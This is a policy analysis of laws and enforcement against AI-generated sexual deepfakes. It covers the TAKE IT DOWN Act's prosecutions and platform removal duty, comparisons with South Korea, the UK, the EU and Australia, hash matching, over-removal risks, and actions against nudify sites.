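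Two parts of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's wording could make prosecution harder. A forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person, so a crude fake may fall outside the Act even if it humiliates the victim. The Act also does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that a court could decide that sending an image to one other person is not publishing it. If the court found the word ambiguous, it might have to interpret it in the defendant's favour.

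Making an image is not an offence under the Act. If the student from the earlier example makes a fake nude of an adult classmate and keeps it, he has not broken this law, although he might have broken a state law such as the one in Texas. If he sends the picture to a single friend, it is unclear whether he has broken the Act. His classmate may also be unable to sue under federal law. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the Act does not expressly let victims sue, and that courts have not settled whether an older federal right to sue over real intimate images extends to fakes.

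### The first conviction

James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, reconstructed the case from court papers. Strahler sent texts and violent voicemails from unknown numbers to a woman who had ended a relationship. He also sent her nude images of herself, including real photographs and AI-made videos that showed her having sex with various men, including her father. She confided in Strahler without knowing he was the sender, and he told her that his heart hurt to see it happening.

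She went to the police in Hilliard, Ohio, in January 2025, and Strahler admitted sending the messages when officers questioned him two days later. The police could do little with the confession. A detective on the case told A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted* that Ohio had no sextortion law at the time and that distributing the images was only a misdemeanour. Strahler was soon free, though a protection order barred him from contacting the woman.

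The messages seemed to stop for about three months. In April her co-workers began to receive them, including at least one image he had already admitted sending. Police warned him again, seized his phone and found that he had targeted other women he had dated, and their mothers. He sent some of them AI-made images and threatened to circulate the images unless they sent him real ones. More women came forward in June. Police arrested him on 12 June 2025, and federal charges followed on 23 June.

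The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes the case of a man named Strahler, who had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone. He put the faces of boys from his community into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. Investigators flagged another 2,400 images and videos on the phone. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years.

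The new law can account for very little of Strahler's 15-year sentence, although the Ohio television station WHIO-TV quoted the US attorney, Dominick Gerace, crediting the law and calling the sentence a warning to others. Publishing forgeries of adults carries at most two years. Cyberstalking normally carries at most five, and Beck counts two such charges, so the three counts would reach only 12 years even if the judge ran them one after another. Producing obscene images of child sexual abuse carries between five and 20 years. Someone who did everything Strahler did to the women, and nothing to the children, could probably not have received his sentence.

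The Act had also been in force for only 24 days when he was arrested. By then a confession, misdemeanour charges, a protection order and the loss of his phone had all failed to stop him, so a two-year maximum sentence may do little to deter a man like this. Prison has at least kept him away from his victims.

### Who else the government has charged

By July 2026 Beck had found charges against two more people under the Act. Both were arrested in May and had posted to large audiences. Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, allegedly published at least 360 albums of fakes of about 90 women on a site for sharing pornography. Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums of about 50 women. The figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, which does not name the AI tools. Most of Shannon's alleged victims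 were famous. Hernandez's included women he knew, and *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (Offenhartz, 2026) reports that some had recently graduated from high school.

Neither man was hard to trace. According to Beck, the FBI matched Shannon's profile picture on the site to his motor-vehicle records. Hernandez was more careful and used anonymous email addresses. But according to the legal site FindLaw, he gave himself away through similar account names in several places and an Instagram account in his own name that listed an email address connected with the uploads. The FBI also traced the internet address behind the posts to the town where he had gone to high school.

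The Justice Department says each man faces a maximum of two years in prison. FindLaw reads the Act as allowing two years for every image or video, and the complaint against Hernandez lists 57. In principle, prosecutors who charged each post separately could therefore ask for far more than two years.

Other federal cases use older laws. Anthony Belford, 21, of New York, allegedly posted AI-made nudes of a Georgia college student from fake accounts, some in her name, between January and March 2025, before the Act existed. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that he faced one count of cyberstalking (*New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge After Posting AI-Generated Nude Images*). The announcement does not explain how investigators linked the accounts to him.

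Prison sentences are much longer when children are involved. Austin Pittman, of Hilliard, received 14 years for distributing real abuse images and using AI to make new ones from pictures of children he had access to. The case began with several tipline reports in January 2025 about his activity on the messaging app Kik, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*. A Utah man received five years for possession alone after police found digitally altered images on his phone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years' Imprisonment* (2026).

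Part of the difference between the two kinds of case comes from the tipline. American online services must report apparent CSAM to the tipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and the centre passes the reports to police. Services have no such duty when a fake nude shows an adult, so somebody has to notice the image, recognise the person in it and complain.

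Investigators have also pursued the people who run the sites. In June 2026 the American authorities used the Act to seize two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which held hundreds of thousands of fakes according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. French police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice who had allegedly helped to run them. In October the FBI and the French authorities seized two more sites, which sold CSAM, and arrested a suspected administrator aged 25, according to CyberScoop's *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (2026). One operator may serve thousands of uploaders, so arresting an operator probably matters more than arresting an uploader.

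Many offenders are children. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles cases about fake nudes, told NPR that he now has five or six such cases at any one time, and that in most of them both the victims and the offenders were between 14 and 16. Offenhartz mentions two boys at a private school in Pennsylvania who received probation in March 2026 for making explicit images of classmates. Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College of Criminal Justice told A&E that the behaviour is too pervasive for federal prosecutors to handle, and that state laws are needed most.

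### Countries that punish making, requesting or viewing

South Korea has pursued individual users harder than any other country. In August 2024 Korean journalists exposed a network of Telegram groups, many of them organised by school, in which members traded sexual deepfakes of girls and women they knew. One channel had over 200,000 members and used a bot that turned ordinary photographs into nudes. The next month the National Assembly made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view such images, punishable by up to three years in prison. It also raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing them to seven years and removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute them.

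The National Police Agency recorded the following numbers of deepfake sex-crime cases:

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 |
| 2022 | 160 |
| 2023 | 180 |
| 2024 | 1,202 |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 1,553 |

Police apprehended 682 suspects in 2024, and 548 of them (80%) were teenagers. About 100 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. In the year to October 2025, teenagers still made up about three in five suspects.

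The numbers show that a police force that makes this a priority can identify hundreds of people a year, but not whether abuse fell afterwards. The jump in 2024 came with enormous publicity, which led more victims to check and complain, and with a special police crackdown, so recorded cases would have risen even if the number of fakes had not. The numbers are also weak evidence about whether police can identify people who run models at home, because the user of a Telegram bot sends the photograph to a service that somebody else operates, and then often shares the result in a group where anyone may be taking screenshots. Telegram was long the main obstacle for the police, who said in January 2025 that it had handed over data for the first time.

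In England and Wales, sharing a sexual fake without consent has been an offence since January 2024. Making one, or asking someone else to, became an offence in February 2026, after the Grok scandal led the government to hurry the change into force. This closes the gap that the Take It Down Act leaves open, but it does not help police discover what someone has made. They will usually find the image while searching a device for some other reason, and the new offence then gives them an extra charge. The offence of requesting an image may be easier to use, because everyone can read the requests on boards like the one Cui and colleagues studied.

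Australia's best-known deepfake case shows that punishment can take years even when the offender's identity is known. In 2022 and 2023, Anthony Rotondo posted deepfakes of Australian women on MrDeepFakes. When Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered him to remove them, he replied that the notice meant nothing to him because he did not live in Australia. The regulator took him to the Federal Court, which found him in contempt for ignoring court orders. In September 2025 it imposed a civil penalty of A$343,500. A civil penalty requires less proof than a criminal conviction, but the court could do little to him until he returned to Australia.

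### A man who ran Stable Diffusion at home

*United States v. Anderegg* is the clearest test of what happens to someone who misuses an open image model he runs himself. In May 2024 federal prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children. They said his laptop held more than 13,000 AI-made images, of which hundreds, perhaps thousands, showed naked or partly clothed young children. They also recovered his prompts, which included terms meant to stop the model from drawing adults.

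Police found him through a report from Instagram, not through the model. He had allegedly sent some of the images over Instagram to a 15-year-old boy and explained how he made them, and Instagram reported the account to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. If he had kept everything on the laptop, Instagram would have had nothing to report.

The children in Anderegg's pictures did not exist. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban sexual images of imaginary children as child pornography, because no child is abused to make them. The government can still prosecute people over such images if they are obscene, so it charged Anderegg under an obscenity statute with producing, distributing and possessing them, and with sending obscene material to a minor.

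In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state cannot punish a person merely for having obscene material in his own home. The Supreme Court later made an exception for abuse images of real children, but the judge did not think the exception covered images that depict no real child. He let the other three charges stand. The government appealed the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Wisconsin.

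The ruling's protection is narrow. It covers possessing the images, but the charge of producing them survived, and anyone who makes such images on his own computer can face that charge too. It also does not help a person who starts from a photograph of a real child, since appeals courts have generally treated such images as unprotected. The Utah man, for example, got five years for possessing them. Still, private collections of wholly synthetic images are the hardest for police to discover, and if the ruling stands, prosecutors will be unable to charge their owners with possession, the easiest charge to prove.

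### Whether open weights hid the offenders

The cases in which it is publicly known how police found the suspect do not quite fit the idea that open weights hide offenders. If they did, police would be expected to catch people who use hosted tools through those tools' records, and to miss people who run models at home. Another such case is that of Hugh Nelson, of Bolton in England, who was sentenced to 18 years in prison in October 2024 for making and selling abuse images based on photographs of real children. He was caught after he discussed his prices with an undercover officer in a chat room.

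| Person | What led police to him | Image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strahler | A victim's complaint about his messages | Dozens of AI platforms and web-based models on his phone |
| Shannon | Public uploads, then a profile picture | Not named |
| Hernandez | Public uploads, then reused account names and an internet address | Not named |
| Pittman | Reports about his activity on Kik | Not named |
| Anderegg | Instagram's report on his account | Stable Diffusion on his own computer |
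| Nelson | A conversation with an undercover officer | Daz 3D, a desktop program with AI features |

The first lead did not come from an image tool's records in any of the six cases. Two men were found through what they published, one through his threats to a woman who knew him, and one through what he told a stranger. Pittman and Anderegg were found through reports about a messaging account, so a service's records did matter in their cases, but they had used that service to send images, not to make them. Only Anderegg is known to have run an open model on his own machine. The same trail would have led to each man whichever model he had used.

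This supports the user-liability position in one respect, because people who publish or send images risk being identified in the same way whether the weights are open or closed. Police usually find the rest of the evidence on the seized device. Strahler's phone, for example, contained evidence of victims they had not known about.

But all six people in the table were caught, so it could not include anyone who makes images at home and shows them to nobody, however many such people there are. Hosted services sometimes report what their users ask for or upload. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2025, but nobody can send such a report about a model running offline. Open weights therefore help some offenders avoid detection, mainly those who never share anything. This is a serious problem for CSAM, because police treat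 private collections as a sign of possible danger to real children. It matters less for fake nudes of adults in the United States, where federal law would not punish someone who makes them and keeps them private.

Running a model at home may also be less of an advantage than it was. Koltai told NPR that people once had to learn to install software on their own devices, but can now go to a website and type a prompt. Most people who want a fake nude have no need to hide from the site's operator, who is unlikely to report them. Koltai also described operators who buy the same site name under several domain endings so that the site will survive a shutdown. If police cannot find the company behind a site, its server logs are of little use to them.

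### How much punishment an offender can expect

Economists often describe deterrence by the expected penalty, the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence. A two-year sentence with a 1% chance of conviction gives an expected penalty of about a week. Nobody knows how many people publish sexual fakes, so any estimate of their chance of conviction is rough, but even a rough estimate is informative.

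Cui and colleagues counted 24,105 AI-made items on one 4chan board in 41 days. At that rate, the board would receive about 215,000 a year. If the average maker posted 100 items a year, the board would have had about 2,100 makers. Beck counted three defendants in the Act's first 14 months, or about 2.6 a year. If every maker on the board were subject to American law, and all these prosecutions were of makers on that board, each maker would have had about a 0.12% chance of being charged in a given year. If every charge led to the maximum sentence of two years, the expected penalty for a year of posting would be about 21 hours in prison.

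The result depends heavily on the assumed number of items per person:

| Items posted by each maker in a year | Makers on the board | Chance of a charge in a year | Expected penalty at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21,500 | 0.012% | 2 hours |
| 100 | 2,150 | 0.12% | 21 hours |
| 1,000 | 215 | 1.2% | 9 days |

Some of these assumptions make the penalty look too small, since many of the makers probably live outside the United States and the calculation leaves out state prosecutions. Others make it look too large, since the calculation covers only one board among many sites and nobody has reported that any of the three defendants posted there. Even if all three received Strahler's 15 years, the middle estimate would rise only to about a week.

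South Korea does better, with police apprehending 57 suspects for every 100 cases recorded in 2024. If victims reported one offence in ten, an offender's chance of being identified would be about 6%, and the expected penalty, assuming the same two-year sentence, would be about six weeks. If they reported one in a hundred, it would be four days. The true expected penalty is lower in both cases, because most of the suspects were teenagers, who seldom go to prison for two years. The comparison still suggests that most of the difference between the countries comes from how many people the police look for rather than how severe the law is.

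On these numbers, longer sentences would achieve very little. Doubling the American maximum to four years would add 21 hours to the middle estimate. Doubling the number of people caught would also add 21 hours to the estimate, but it would probably deter more people, since criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity.

An average also hides how much the risk of punishment varies from person to person. Strahler harassed women who knew him, through their phones and their workplaces, so he was likely to be caught from the first complaint. A stranger who fulfils anonymous requests on a board runs a far smaller risk. Someone who makes a fake of an adult at home and never shares it commits no offence under the Take It Down Act, so he runs no risk of punishment under it.

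People who misuse open models also risk consequences other than prison. A boy whose school finds out may be expelled, and a man may lose his job after an arrest that never leads to a conviction. Potential offenders do not know how likely they are to be punished, and news of a 15-year sentence may lead them to overestimate the risk. Elizabeth Jaffe, a law professor who spoke to A&E, expects the publicity around Strahler to deter people for roughly this reason. She may be right about adults who read the news, but the 14-year-olds in Faranda-Diedrich's cases are less likely to have heard of him.

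## Does removing images on request limit the harm?

Few people who publish sexual fakes will ever face charges, and a conviction comes months or years after the images appear. Victims usually want the images taken down sooner, and the second half of the Take It Down Act lets them demand this from platforms. A platform can remove an image without knowing who posted it or which program made it, so the duty applies whether the model's weights were open or closed. Open weights matter after the removal, when the person who made the image makes another.

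### What a platform has to do

The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act's criminal offences. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it covers public websites, apps and online services that either mainly give users a place to post their own material or publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. It excludes email and broadband providers, as well as sites that mostly publish material they have chosen themselves, such as a news site with a comment section. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the duty, counts social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming platforms as covered.

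A request goes through these steps:

1. The person in the image, or someone she has authorised, writes to the platform. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature (an electronic one will do), enough information to find the image, a short statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent, and contact details.
2. The platform removes the image within 48 hours of receiving the request.
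3. Within the same 48 hours, the platform makes reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".
4. The platform tells her what it did. The FTC recommends this step, along with a reference number for each request.

A platform that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

The rule about copies is the least settled part. In its guide for businesses, the FTC tells platforms that they must find and remove duplicates, but the Act requires only reasonable efforts, and Orrick notes that nobody knows yet what those are. The rule also covers only identical copies, so if the student from the earlier example posts a second fake of the same classmate in a different pose, the classmate has to send another request.

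The Act probably does not help her either if he trains an adapter on her face and uploads it to a model host. The Act applies to images, and the adapter is a file of numbers that produces images of her only when someone runs it.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began with letters from its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to 15 companies in the week before the deadline. The recipients listed in FTC (2026) include social networks such as TikTok, Reddit and X, the dating companies Bumble and Match Group, and general technology firms such as Apple and Microsoft. On 19 May the agency opened a website where people can report a platform that ignored a valid removal request or offers no way to make one. The next day it sent warnings to a dozen companies that offer nudify tools.

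It is hard to tell what came of this, because the FTC does not seem to have published how many complaints it has received, and no case against a platform under the removal duty had come to light by early December 2026. In late September the FTC was still explaining to the public how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In October the FTC (2026) sued the operator of a paid service for victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish someone's intimate images, alleging that the operator misled customers about whether it could identify the criminals and stop them. That case does not concern a platform's failure to remove images.

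Most large platforms had at least built a process in time. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms, repeated three times between 12 and 19 May. The reporters found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting routes were awkward. Bluesky's was inside its "Adult content" menu and seemed to require an account, although the FTC expects platforms to accept requests from people without one. Rachel Keels, a Cornell student, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results, so a victim may find a company that charges for removal before she finds the free form.

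Having a request form does not show that a platform acts on the requests. In *Hey Platforms*, Techdirt asked companies to publish how many requests they receive, what share they reject, how long removal takes on average and how many posts they later restore. The Act does not require this, and Techdirt accepted that it might be too soon for figures covering the first half of 2026. Until companies release such numbers, the best evidence about whether platforms respond to a legal duty comes from copyright.

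### The copyright route and the test on X

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects a platform from liability for its users' copyright infringement if it promptly removes infringing material after a notice. Victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) have long used this system to get images removed, but it suits them badly because the photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph. If a woman's former boyfriend posts intimate pictures of her, she can send a notice for the selfies she took but usually not for the photographs he took. The system can be even less useful against AI images. A fake made directly from her selfie copies something she owns, but an image from an adapter trained on 20 photographs may not recognisably copy any of them.

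Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, tested how much difference legal backing makes to a removal request. They generated nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the pictures resembled no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts. The researchers reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and those from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibited, and monitored the posts for 21 days.

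| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts X removed | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | No removals in 21 days |
| Accounts X temporarily suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The sample is small, and X may have judged whole accounts instead of single posts, so it is fairer to count ten accounts than 50 images. Even then, a split this clean would occur by chance only once in 252 tries. The comparison is flawed, however, because X's nudity form, unlike its copyright form, asked for official identification, which fictional women don't have. This requirement may explain some of the gap. It is still hard to see why a platform that took its own policy seriously would leave 25 reports unanswered for three weeks.

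In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), Qiwei Li, who led the study, says that X responds to legal pressure and not to its stated policies. If she is right, the Take It Down Act should work on X, because it puts a federal penalty behind the kind of report that X ignored in 2024. On its instruction page for victims, *US Take It Down Act*, X now promises removal within 48 hours and requires no account. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment since the duty began, though one would be cheap and useful.

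The new route should also be safer for victims. When someone files a copyright complaint, X passes their name, email address and street address to the person who posted the image. If the abuser is a stranger, this could be worse for the victim than leaving the picture up.

### Removal duties in Europe

The general laws on online services in the EU and the UK do not set a deadline in hours for removing content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone notify them of illegal content and to decide on each notice in a timely and careful way. The UK's Online Safety Act requires services to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, and treats intimate image abuse as a priority offence. Both laws differ from the American one in how they handle mistakes.

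| Law | Who can ask | Time limit | If the request was wrong | What the platform risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | The person depicted, or someone she authorises | 48 hours | No appeal required, and no penalty for bad faith | $53,088 per violation |
| DMCA | The copyright owner or an agent | Promptly | The poster can contest the notice, and a knowing lie can lead to damages | Losing its protection from copyright suits |
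| EU Digital Services Act | Anyone | Timely | The poster can appeal, and platforms must suspend people who keep sending baseless notices | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Anyone | Swiftly | The poster can complain to the platform | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

European regulators can also go beyond individual notices and examine how a platform runs its service. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 over Grok and sexual images, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) note in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Such an investigation suits a case like Grok's better than thousands of separate removal requests would.

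However, a notice under the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to the service that receives it. Akamai, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors so that pages load faster, acts on these notices but warns that removing its copy does not remove the original from the publisher's server.

### How a fingerprint finds copies

Hash matching reduces the number of requests a victim has to send. A program turns an image into a short string of digits, called a hash, and compares it with a list of hashes from images that people have already reported. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash that Meta published in 2019, shrinks the picture, measures its broad patterns of light and dark, and records them as 256 ones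 and zeros. If two hashes differ in 31 places or fewer, the software normally treats the pictures as the same. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128.

StopNCII, which a British charity runs, uses hashes to let adults block an image on many platforms at once. The victim's own phone or computer calculates the hash, and only the hash goes to StopNCII, so she doesn't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating companies compare the hashes with what people post on their services. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for images of minors. In its *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*, the FTC asked the large platforms to consider using hashes and sharing them with both services, but the Act doesn't require them to share anything.

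Lawyers and researchers describe the technique rather differently. Orrick recommends perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies, while Li and colleagues call it a partial solution because people can edit an image and upload it again. Both are right, depending on the edit:

| What someone posts | Cryptographic hash | Perceptual hash | Does the victim need a new request? |
|---|---|---|---|
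| The same file | Match | Match | No |
| The same picture, resized or saved at lower quality | No match | Usually a match | Probably not |
| The same picture, heavily cropped or with a wide border | No match | Often no match | Possibly, if the platform does not find it another way |
| A second fake from the same photograph, with the same pose and background | No match | Sometimes a match | Probably, since the image is not identical |
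| A new fake with another pose and setting | No match | No match | Yes |

### One photograph, 50 variants and ten sites

Suppose the student uses one photograph of his classmate to generate 50 fakes at home, each with a different pose and background, and posts all 50 on each of ten sites, for a total of 500 posts. Six of the sites check both old and new posts against StopNCII's list. Two more obey removal requests but do not use the list, and the last two do neither.

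She finds one of the pictures on one of the six sites and reports it. What happens next depends on how much more she does:

| What she does | Posts removed | Posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Reports one picture on one site | 1 | 499 |
| Also gives that picture's hash to StopNCII | 6 | 494 |
| Finds all 50 pictures and gives StopNCII every hash | 300 | 200 |
| Also reports all 50 pictures to each of the two sites that do not use the list | 400 | 100 |

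Hash matching saves her from reporting all 400 posts. She reports one copy of each picture, plus the 100 posts on the two sites outside the scheme. If someone reposts one of the 50 pictures on the six sites in the scheme next year, the software should catch it without another report from her. But she still has to find each picture first, because the hash of one picture doesn't match the other 49.

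The student can now make 50 more images. If his computer needs ten seconds to make each one and she needs five minutes to find and hash it, he spends about eight minutes and she spends more than four hours. He pays nothing per image and has no account to suspend. The operator of a hosted service could have closed his account after the first complaint or refused further edits of the same face.

A hosted service makes this harder only if its operator tries to prevent it. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and analysed about 50,000 in which Grok produced an image. Around 3% of these (about 1,500) contained a sexualised image of a real person that the researchers judged non-consensual. Users often asked for a series of small edits, first for more revealing clothes, then for a different pose or angle. Every edit creates a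 new image with its own hash. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

Many of those pictures may also fall outside the Act. Techdirt points out that bikini and lingerie pictures do not meet the Act's definition of an intimate image, so a victim who wants one removed must rely on the platform's own rules. X did not apply its own rules in the 2024 experiment.

The classmate in the example faces a persistent abuser. Most cases are probably smaller, since fakes of private individuals seldom spread beyond one thread on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied. A single removal request helps much more when the victim faces one picture on one large platform.

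### False requests and over-removal

The main objection to the Act is that platforms will remove posts that should have stayed up. A platform that refuses a valid request may have to pay a penalty, but the Act protects one that removes a lawful post in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech. President Trump gave critics some reason to worry when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself too.

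The size of the penalty shows why she expects this. Suppose a platform receives a request that it thinks is 99% likely to be false. If it refuses and turns out to be wrong, it owes $53,088, so refusing has an expected cost of about $531. Wrongly removing the post has no legal cost. This assumes that the FTC catches every wrongful refusal, which it will not. If it penalised one in a thousand, the expected cost would be 53 cents, and the platform could save money by not reading the requests. Weak enforcement would therefore reduce wrongful removals, but it would also make it cheap to ignore victims. Pfefferkorn expects enforcement to vary with politics, so X, which is close to the administration, might face little consequence while less favoured companies rush to comply.

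Copyright notices show what large-scale removal looks like. Between January and June 2026, people asked Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to drop about 254.7 million links for copyright reasons, and Microsoft agreed in 99.71% of cases. That rate covers only requests in the proper legal form, so it does not prove that Bing approves every request it receives. But the total works out at about 1.4 million links a day, too many for anyone to examine with care. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, reports in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that abuse of the copyright system continues and that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit it.

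The DMCA already lets people sue over knowingly false notices, so Automattic's experience suggests that adding a similar penalty to the Take It Down Act would not stop abuse by itself. A right of appeal would probably help more. The platform could still remove the image within 48 hours and consider the poster's objection afterwards, without delaying removal for victims. Congress would have to keep the victim's details from the poster, because disclosing them is the worst feature of the copyright route.

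Nobody yet knows how common false requests are under the Act. Concern about them is a reasonable inference from the incentives and from copyright, but settling the question would require the figures that Techdirt wants platforms to publish.

### What faster removal is worth

Supporters of the duty can accept that copies survive and still argue that each removal reduces harm by reducing the number of people who see the image. This argument is weaker for the first days than for the following years. Li and colleagues cite research that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, but a platform may lawfully take 48 hours after a request, and the victim cannot send the request until she finds the image. By the time the platform removes it, most of the first wave of viewers may already have seen it.

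The longer term matters too, because images that nobody removes can stay online for years. Techdirt objects to the Act but thinks the duty to remove images could do a lot of good over that time. Victims fear, among other things, that an employer or a new partner will search for their name and find the pictures. Removing the copies that appear in search results would ease that fear, even if other copies remain on obscure forums.

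Removing images on request still leaves the work to victims. Li told Hindi that survivors have to search for their own abuse, document it, report it, check what happened and begin again when it appears elsewhere. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper, finds reporting systems opaque, inconsistent and burdensome. Hash matching removes some of this repetition, and a single form that every platform accepted would remove more. Even with both, victims would still have to look for pictures that no one has reported yet.

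Victims have more difficulty requesting removal of images shared in private groups. The Act covers messaging services, but Indicator notes that much of this material circulates in closed groups and disappearing messages that the victim cannot see. If the student posts his fake in a class group chat, she depends on another member to tell her and pass on enough detail for a request. The service might then delete the message within 48 hours, but the whole class may already have seen it.

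Some public sites will not cooperate either. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that ignores both copyright notices and Take It Down requests. It also finds that posts on 4chan disappear before a notice could take effect, though anyone who saved the picture can post it again. When a site refuses to remove an image, the victim's best option is often to ask a search engine to drop the link. Google has a form for fake sexual images, and a page that no longer appears in searches for her name will reach far fewer of the people she knows.

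## Can nudify apps and model hosts be made to stop?

Removing an image doesn't disable the tool that made it, so several authorities have tried to shut down the tools instead. Most have targeted nudify sites, which rely on outside firms for servers and payments.

### The FTC's letters to 12 companies

On 20 May 2026 the FTC warned a dozen companies that offer tools for making fake nudes. In the letter, which the FTC (2026) published without the companies' names, Christopher Mufarrige, head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform under the Take It Down Act and that it gave people no way to request the removal of intimate images. He did not accuse the companies of offering tools for making fake nudes. He asked each company to get in touch within 48 hours and noted that the agency had made no formal finding.

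He could not accuse them of much more under the Act, which contains no offence of running a nudify tool. A nudify company could probably comply by adding a form to its site and keep trading. The form would help almost nobody, because the site sends the picture straight to the customer and the woman in it cannot tell where it came from. In *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), the city attorney, David Chiu, says it is almost impossible to work out which website made an image.

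The FTC does have a broader power to sue over unfair business practices, which it used in 2018 against Emp Media for disclosing people's intimate images without their consent. It could try the same argument against companies that sell fakes, but no such case against any of the 12 sites had become public by early December 2026. The agency also withheld their names, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether the sites changed anything.

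### San Francisco's lawsuit

Chiu had acted against the sites more directly, suing their owners in August 2024 after two of his litigators, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls who had been victims of AI-made pornography. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), the defendants owned 16 of the most popular nudify sites, which together had over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Chiu relied on state and federal laws against deepfake, revenge and child pornography, and on California's law against unfair competition. He told Mantzarlis he was surprised that nobody had gone after these sites before.

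Finding the owners took a long time. The first complaint listed some of them only as unnamed "Doe" defendants. An amended complaint in March 2025 named more, including two companies registered in Estonia. By February 2026 Chiu's office had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win by default against at least three others, who had not defended the case, and was still trying to serve one more.

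The sites closed faster than the court case progressed. Ten had gone offline or become unreachable from California by June 2025, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), and some domain name registrars had agreed to help. A registrar can disable a site's address without knowing who owns the site. But eight months later the total had risen only to 11, which suggests the easy closures came first.

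The default judgments may matter more than they seem to. When Chiu filed the suit, Riana Pfefferkorn told Fortune (2024) that foreign owners would be hard to bring to justice, but that if they ignored the case, the city might win orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment firms that would shut down the sites anyway. Such orders would apply the intermediary position through an ordinary court, without a new statute.

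The money involved is less impressive. Briver, the first company to settle, had run two sites and paid $100,000. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), written for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, examines how nudify services make money. One leading service claims that people who recommend it have earned $2.6 million in commission. Patane could not verify the figure, but if it is roughly right, a service of that size could treat a $100,000 penalty as a minor expense. The settlement also permanently bars Briver and its owners from running any such site, which probably hurts them more than the payment.

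### Actions by Meta, Australia and Britain

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline, the company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, in Hong Kong to stop it from advertising on Meta's services. Even a complete win would not shut down the apps, and CrushAI was one of many advertisers. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reported that Meta ran at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools that autumn, bringing the total Indicator found in 2025 to more than 25,000. Meta took money for these ads while promising to keep them out. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted at least 4,431 that had run since 4 December. Some led to services that never delivered the promised nudes, so scammers seem to have joined the trade.

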